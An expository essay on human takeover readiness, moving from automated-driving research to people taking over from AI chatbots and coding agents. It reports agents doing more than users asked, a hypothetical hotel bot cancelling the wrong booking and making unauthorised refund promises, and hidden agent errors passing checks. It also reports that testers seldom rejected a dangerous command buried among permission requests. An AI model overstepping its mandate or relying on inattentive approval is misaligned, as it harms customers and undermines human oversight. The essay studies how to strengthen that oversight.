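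For the first two measures, a person has to read the chats or a language model has to sort them, while the other two can come from ordinary company records. All four should cover conversations of similar difficulty, or a company will again mistake harder cases for worse handoffs. The measure of contact within days should also include chats that never reached a person, since companies that track containment count those as successes.

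The length of the follow-up period also matters. The hotel bot promised a refund within five days, so a customer who never received it might not complain until the sixth. That complaint would fall within Alibaba's seven-day measure but after the 72-hour period in New York City's proposed rule. The hotel could find the problem sooner, without relying on a complaint, by checking on the fifth day whether the $240 had been paid.

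## Why drivers are slow to take back control from an automated car

Researchers studied how people take over from machines in factories, aircraft and cars long before people supervised chatbots. They have timed the takeover most closely in cars, where a driver who reacts too late can crash.

With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. With conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. In both cases, the driver can end up out of the loop, meaning they have lost track of the driving because the car was doing it.

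### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have only watched for a long time may perform like beginners, overshooting a setting and having to correct it instead of changing it smoothly with a few actions.

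Operators also need an up-to-date mental picture of the plant, including what it is likely to do next. In plants run by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to act immediately must decide with much less information.

People are bad at the constant watching that might keep them aware of what is happening. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. The operator's job is therefore boring but carries heavy responsibility. Better automation also gives the operator fewer chances to practice, so the most reliable systems may require the most training.

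Bainbridge drew on other people's research rather than running an experiment. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of Bainbridge's argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend or make decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do.

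Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In this experiment, automation mainly weakened understanding. Participants still noticed the basic facts but were less able to say what they meant for the task. Those who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive thinking, since people watching a machine decide don't have to work through the information as they would to decide themselves.

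### From the alert to steady steering

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while its driver reads a magazine. It detects a broken-down truck in its lane, seven seconds ahead, and sounds an alert. The driver now has to:

1. notice the alert and recognize what it means;
2. look up at the road;
3. put down the magazine, take hold of the wheel and move a foot to the pedals;
4. understand the scene, including whether another car is coming up in the next lane;
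5. choose whether to brake or change lanes;
6. carry out the maneuver and steady the car.

These steps can overlap, so a driver may brake before fully understanding the scene. Most studies measure takeover time, which runs from the alert or the hazard's appearance to the driver's first input. Researchers commonly define that input as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

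Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and found an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In that time, the car in the example would travel about 91 of the 233 meters to the truck. The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

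The physical steps at the beginning are fairly predictable. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready to drive hardly changed between scenarios. This may be because grabbing the wheel is partly a reflex. A driver can do it without knowing what is in the next lane.

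Steadying the car takes much longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues analyzed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off once the driver had looked away from the center of the road for at least ten seconds. Drivers received no request to take over beforehand.

Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds. The number then rose sharply and settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometer in that time. The car's position in its lane varied less during the first ten seconds than immediately afterwards, probably because drivers were barely steering, so a car can look steady before its driver has taken control.

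The burst of corrections resembles the overshooting of Bainbridge's operator. But these drivers had probably lost the feel of the car and the road, not their skills, since a few minutes of automation is too short for skills to fade. They did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they were looking away. In the second case, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

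The 2.72-second average measures when drivers begin driving and Merat and colleagues' figure measures when their driving becomes stable, so the two are compatible. An advance warning might also have shortened the unstable period by letting drivers prepare before they had control.

Drivers are slower to start taking back control when nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive on a simulated highway with no emergency and told them to take over on request, but only when they felt safe.

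| Before the request | Median takeover time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the car | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 to 25.8 seconds |
| Reading | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 to 21.0 seconds |

Drivers could choose to wait, so the longest times don't prove that anyone needed more than 20 seconds, but they show that an average is a poor basis for a deadline. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times.

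### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 seconds |
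| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual alert* | −1.41 seconds |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers who are given more time to take over react more slowly, partly because they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a fast takeover can be a bad sign. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared deadlines of five and seven seconds in a simulator. Drivers first braked or steered after an average of 2.1 seconds with the shorter deadline and 2.9 seconds with the longer one. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time reacted faster but generally worse. According to Liang and colleagues, even the drivers with seven seconds had low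 situation awareness.

The effect of holding a device is less certain than it appears in the table. When Zhang and colleagues accounted statistically for urgency, traffic and other differences between the studies, the delay was only about 0.6 seconds. It was still one of the larger effects, which supports their advice to ban handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

Practice affects how quickly drivers take back control. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car rarely hands back control may be slower than these averages suggest.

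The type of alert matters mainly because a driver who is reading can miss a silent one. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers take over faster on average, though they might still help drivers choose the right response. Older drivers were not consistently slower than younger ones, possibly because they were more cautious and took over sooner.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. People may feel less urgency in a simulator because they can't get hurt, and takeovers in real cars seem to be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers. But those takeovers were by professional test drivers, who expect trouble, so their times may be a poor guide to those of ordinary owners. The averages in Zhang and colleagues' data also leave out drivers who never responded, which are the most dangerous cases.

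### How much time the car should give

Liang and colleagues found no takeover time that suits every situation and no agreed measure of a good takeover. Recommended deadlines in the experiments they compared ranged from five seconds at 72 km/h to 15 seconds at 60 km/h, so differences in speed can't explain the disagreement. Some researchers prioritized safety, while others also considered comfort or efficiency.

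Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time given = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the experiments where both could be calculated, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended time came after the driver's first input. The buffer is the researchers' recommended time minus the drivers' takeover time, so it isn't a proven safe margin.

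Giving drivers too much time could also cause problems, because a driver who sees no danger may treat an early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as drivers get more time and then gradually decline, but they have not measured the full curve.

UN Regulation 157, which sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, except after a severe failure. The car keeps driving during that time. If the driver still has not responded, it may then begin its emergency stopping procedure.

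A ten-second limit is much longer than the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data, but shorter than the slowest times in Eriksson and Stanton's study. It is also much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in Merat and colleagues' study took to steady the car. A driver who takes over in the ninth second meets the limit but may still be steering unsteadily half a minute later. The emergency stop protects drivers who don't respond, but it doesn't protect those who take over before they are ready.

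### Six causes of poor readiness

Drivers can take over late or clumsily for several reasons. Separating these reasons lets readers check which ones apply to other work, such as taking over from an AI agent.

| Cause | What it does to the driver | Example without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline of seconds | Forces a decision before the driver has checked the scene | The car has already parked and can wait |
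| A situation that keeps changing | Makes what the driver saw a moment ago out of date | A chess player's clock is running, but the board stays the same |
| A duty to watch something that rarely fails | Lets attention drift during long uneventful periods | The driver may read until an alert sounds |
| Lost situation awareness | Leaves the driver unsure what other cars are doing and what will happen next | The driver was steering until a moment ago |
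| Fading skill | Makes steering and judgment worse after long reliance on automation | The driver still drives manually every day |
| Unclear responsibility | Lets the driver assume that the car will deal with the danger | The driver knows exactly when the car stops being in charge |

The evidence is strongest for the deadline and lost situation awareness, which researchers have tested directly. In Zhang and colleagues' data, surrounding traffic added about half a second to takeovers, which fits the idea that a changing scene takes longer to understand. The case against making drivers watch for long periods comes mainly from the attention experiments that Bainbridge cited.

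Fading skill is harder to test, because a simulator session is too short to show how years of automation affect a driver. Of the possible causes of slow reactions, unclear responsibility has the least evidence, and Liang and colleagues discuss it mainly as a legal problem. After a crash, a manufacturer could argue that the driver ignored a timely request to take over, and the driver could reply that the car's generous warnings had encouraged complacency.

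Each cause needs a different remedy. A longer deadline gives the driver time to check what is in the next lane, but a driver whose skills have faded from lack of use also needs practice.

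## Whether people taking over from AI agents have the same readiness problems

A person who takes over from a chatbot or a coding agent usually doesn't face a hazard seven seconds away, as a driver might. But a short deadline is only one of the six causes of poor readiness in drivers, and the other five could affect anyone who watches a machine work or steps in when it stops. The table shows whether each cause applies to three kinds of receiver. Its entries are judgments because researchers have measured only some of the causes in some of the receivers.

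| Cause in driving | On-call service employee | Worker supervising AI chats alongside other chats | Developer or office worker whose agent stops midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline of seconds | Milder: a customer is waiting, but will usually wait a few minutes | Milder, but the customer is already in mid-conversation | Mostly absent |
| A situation that keeps changing | Mostly absent, apart from the customer's mood | Present: the chat moves on while the worker is in another one | Mostly absent once the agent has stopped |
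| A duty to watch something that rarely fails | Absent | Partly present: the worker must watch, but the agent fails often | Partly present: many users stop watching |
| Lost situation awareness | Different: the employee never had any | Present | Present, although the user knows the goal |
| Fading skill | Possible but unmeasured | Possible, less likely while the worker still handles whole chats | Some evidence, mainly from learners |
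| Unclear responsibility | Present when the bot has made promises | Present | Milder |

### Deadlines and changing situations

Most digital tasks can wait while the person taking over reads what happened. A cancelled booking or half-edited code won't change in the meantime, so the deadline usually comes from a waiting customer. The hotel employee can extend it by asking for two minutes to look at the chat, which is well within California's 15-minute limit on holds.

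A worker supervising an AI agent has less time to catch up. The customer is already typing, and the agent may cancel something or make a promise while the worker is busy in another chat. What the worker saw two minutes ago may then be out of date, like a driver's last view of the road before changing the music.

Developers have the most leeway, because they can often undo what the agent did. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked, but they did so in only 13% of those cases. The researchers think takeovers were more common in these cases because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse.

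Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its API are irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and a service chatbot does much the same with every message. Nearly half of the actions in the data came from software engineering, so the low figure is weak evidence about customer service, where an employee may take over after the chatbot has already promised the customer something.

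Some digital work is much closer to driving. On a live phone call, the customer hears every second of silence, and the employee can't easily read a summary while listening. During an outage, a shop loses orders every minute, and more servers may fail while the engineer reads the agent's notes.

Taking over can be worse in trading, because the market keeps moving after the software is stopped. In 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to US stock exchanges. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the firm lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The software was not a language-model agent, but the staff had to work against a deadline in a changing situation, with a poor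 understanding of what the system was doing.

### Whether people watch

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied 12 professional designers working with an AI agent that built web pages on a shared canvas. The designers could see each step and edit the page while the agent worked. The researchers recorded what the designers did during 255 requests to the agent, and later showed them the recordings and asked for their reasons.

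| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things during one request. In 29.8% of requests, they didn't watch at all. They watched closely when they didn't yet know what the agent could do, and turned to their own work when it seemed more important. Some noticed a problem but didn't correct the agent because they were busy and doing so felt like a burden.

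Designers stepped in almost as often because they wanted to see or use a result sooner (14.5% of requests) as because the agent's work was poor (15.3%). A designer who finishes part of a page because it is quicker chooses when to take over, which a driver responding to an alert can't do.

An earlier test with ten other designers used a version of the agent that couldn't distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes reversed them. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening again while the agent was working.

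These were small studies of design tasks that lasted 40 minutes at most. Anthropic has much more data on users of Claude Code, who can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. It found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

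Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, and a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. But users who no longer reject bad actions in advance will also have more of them to interrupt, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured this more directly. 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment, and partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

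That decline resembles the fading attention Bainbridge described, although the testers had no project of their own to protect and Anthropic was arguing for a new product feature. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The contrast suggests people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to many small ones.

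Anthropic has since made automated checks the default for many users. If the checks block three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is close to conditional automation in a car, where the driver can read until the system requests a takeover. It is better than pretending that people read every request, but a user who is interrupted may have missed everything that led up to the interruption.

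Alibaba's supervisors had a different problem because their other chats competed for their attention. They had to take over about two thirds of the agent's chats. If the agent improved until only one chat in 50 needed a worker, the job would become more like the driver's, with long quiet periods and an occasional emergency.

### Losing track and never having been on it

An on-call employee was not following the task before taking over, so they have no lost awareness to recover. They start with no knowledge of the task and depend on what the company passes on, which is easier to fix than lost awareness.

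A car's alert can signal that something is wrong and perhaps where, but it can't describe the traffic in a form the driver can absorb in two seconds, and the description would soon be out of date. The hotel employee needs only a few facts that are easy to put into words and will still be true in five minutes. A good summary can cover all three parts of situation awareness: what is happening (the second booking is cancelled and the refund is unpaid), what it means (the bot stopped only because of its $100 limit), and what comes next (the customer will expect the money by June 9).

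The disadvantage is that the employee has no memory of the conversation to check the summary against. A supervisor who saw the customer ask to keep the second booking might notice that the bot had cancelled it, but an on-call employee would have to find the error in the record.

A user whose coding agent stops knows the goal but may not understand the work done so far. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much such users understand. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it, with help only from the limited chatbot.

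Students who had used the agent produced better games at first but understood their code much less well. They did only slightly better when adding features, and that advantage seems to have come from starting with more complete games. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the starting code, these students did worse.

Reviewing the agent's edits was of limited help. The seven students who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through without reviewing them. But the reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

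People may also not realize what they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. In one task, its billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

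In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, but often they just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the mistake but didn't recognize it.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

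### Whether skills fade

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial for Anthropic with 52 programmers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and fixed them on their own. Those with AI weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

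Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix problems averaged 24% and were also the slowest. But participants chose their own approach, so those who wanted to learn may simply have asked better questions.

This trial tested whether people learn a new skill, whereas the worry about drivers is that they lose one they already have. The results apply best to a junior developer who has never learned to do the agent's job. An experienced developer may or may not remember how to fix the code after months of using an agent.

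Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something closer to a sudden takeover. In their second experiment, some people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, which then disappeared without warning, while others worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 71% and those who had worked alone solved 77%. People who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers solved 65%.

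The AI group had missed some practice and may have lost the habit of making an effort, but they would not have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. They also skipped more problems, though in this experiment that difference could be due to chance. An employee who has just spent an hour approving an agent's work might have a similar problem when a hard case arrives, but a six-point drop in fractions is weak evidence about paid work.

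Skill at the task itself seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Supervising agents may therefore do little to prepare people to take over from them.

No comparable test exists for customer service. Alibaba's supervisors still handled most of their chats from beginning to end, which should have kept their general skills fresh. But they could forget how to handle the standard problems that went to the AI agent, especially if it stopped needing help with them.

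### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the human closest to an accident for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane they suddenly had to fly by hand.

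Suppose the hotel bot promised a refund on a non-refundable rate. The employee who takes over the chat can refuse, contradicting what the customer was told, or pay the refund and break the hotel's rules. The employee had no part in the promise, but the customer sees one continuous chat and may rate the last person in it one out of five. This fits Elish's description quite well.

The company can also be held liable for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to compensate the customer. A company may therefore have to pay for a chatbot's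 promise, while the employee still has the unpleasant conversation and gets the bad rating.

A supervisor is more exposed to blame than an on-call employee. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, supervisors were accountable for each of the agent's chats from the start, so if one went wrong, a manager could say the supervisor should have stepped in. Paying supervisors for those chats regardless of ratings gave them some protection but also less reason to rescue a failing chat, so protecting people from blame can leave customers with worse service.

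The idea applies less well to developers, since they choose what to delegate and can usually inspect the result before using it. Permission requests are an exception. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. If one of those actions deletes a database, the log will record that a person approved it, but not how many other requests that person had already handled that afternoon.

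### The case that the problem recurs

People taking over from AI agents may have the same readiness problems because people understand less of a task when they aren't doing it themselves. Balepur and colleagues found this in people working at a desk, where no car or emergency was involved. The effect doesn't depend on speed, so giving people more time won't necessarily fix it.

Extra time helps only people who know they need it. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could have kept checking, but they were confident and moved on. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the mistake and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of that difference must be time spent fixing it.

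Better agents could also make each takeover harder, because they will have done more of the task before they stop. Bainbridge's point that the operator gets the hardest cases with the least practice applies here too, since it doesn't depend on what the machine controls.

### The case that it does not

Drivers have trouble taking over because they must act before they understand the situation, but most people who take over from software can understand it first. Doctors, engineers and service staff have always taken over unfinished work from colleagues, and the I-PASS program suggests that a better handoff routine can make this safer without taking much longer.

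Experienced developers don't seem to be passive watchers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that they keep control of their agents and don't simply trust the code. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers had to extend a web application without AI. Some received a version that other people had written with an AI assistant and some received one written without AI, and the two groups showed no reliable difference in speed. These developers were in effect on-call receivers, but they inherited finished code, and the assistants of the time did much less independently than current agents.

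An employee who receives an escalated chat also knows from the start that the bot couldn't finish. The participants who missed so many hidden mistakes had no such warning, but they usually recognized a mistake when the checks failed.

This last argument is the strongest, but it is limited because the warning covers only one problem. The hotel bot's message directs the employee to the $100 limit. If the bot also cancelled the wrong booking, nothing in the message points to that mistake, and an employee who has just solved the stated problem may feel finished. People taking over a task that can wait should therefore cope better than drivers with the reason for the handoff, but they may do no better with earlier mistakes that the agent didn't detect.

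Supervisors have less time than a developer and no guarantee of a fresh summary. They may also overestimate how much they know because the chat was on their screen all along.

### Remedies for each cause

**Early warning** helps with deadlines by giving the receiver more time. A supervisor who learns that a chat is going badly can finish a message elsewhere and read the latest messages before the customer gets angry. For an on-call employee, a warning is useful only if it includes the chat or a summary. Too many warnings would be ineffective, since Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated.

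The agent can also give the person more time to take over by doing less while it waits. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, designed a system for self-driving boats that alerts a remote operator and then holds position or makes one cautious maneuver until the operator takes control. The system can't change the planned route. A chatbot could follow a similar rule by telling the customer that a colleague is coming and making no further promises or cancellations. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, more than half of the answers about what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom mentioned limits of this sort, or ways to see and reverse what the agent does.

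**Limits on agents per supervisor** help with divided attention and with chats that change while nobody is looking. Suppose a worker supervises *n* agents, and each of the others has a chance *r* of needing help while the worker is busy with one takeover. If they run into trouble independently, the chance that at least one of them has to wait is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1).

If *r* is 10%, the chance is 27% with four agents and 52% with eight. If better summaries halve the time each takeover needs, *r* falls to about 5%, and the chance with eight agents falls to 30%. A company can therefore lower the chance by reducing the number of agents or shortening the takeovers.

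Direct evidence on such limits comes from ships. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which operators did worse supervising three vessels than one. Having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 also affected how well they took over. Christensen and colleagues know of no convincing demonstration that one person can safely supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Chats are more forgiving, but a strict limit also has a drawback, because a worker with one very reliable agent and nothing else to do would soon be in the position of Bainbridge's bored operator.

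**Rotating staff through whole cases** is meant to keep their skills from fading. The hotel could send some double bookings straight to employees so they stay familiar with the booking system and the usual complications. Developers could write some of their code themselves, or at least ask the agent to explain its approach. Those customers would wait longer and those projects would take longer, and nobody has tested how much practice is enough. Making some workers full-time supervisors of the agent, as Wang and colleagues considered, would work against this.

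Time to read before replying is the best remedy for on-call receivers, whose main problem is that they know nothing about the chat yet. Reading usually doesn't take long, because most service chats are short, but the company has to make sure it doesn't penalize employees for missing speed targets while they read. Reading is less helpful to supervisors who think they already know the chat, unless the screen also shows them what has changed since they last looked.

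None of these measures settles who is responsible for a bot's promise. The employee also needs the authority to keep the promise or quick access to someone who has it, and the record should show that the bot made it. Otherwise, the employee who gets the hotel customer on the sixth day, with the $240 still unpaid, may be blamed for a delay that began before they took over the chat.
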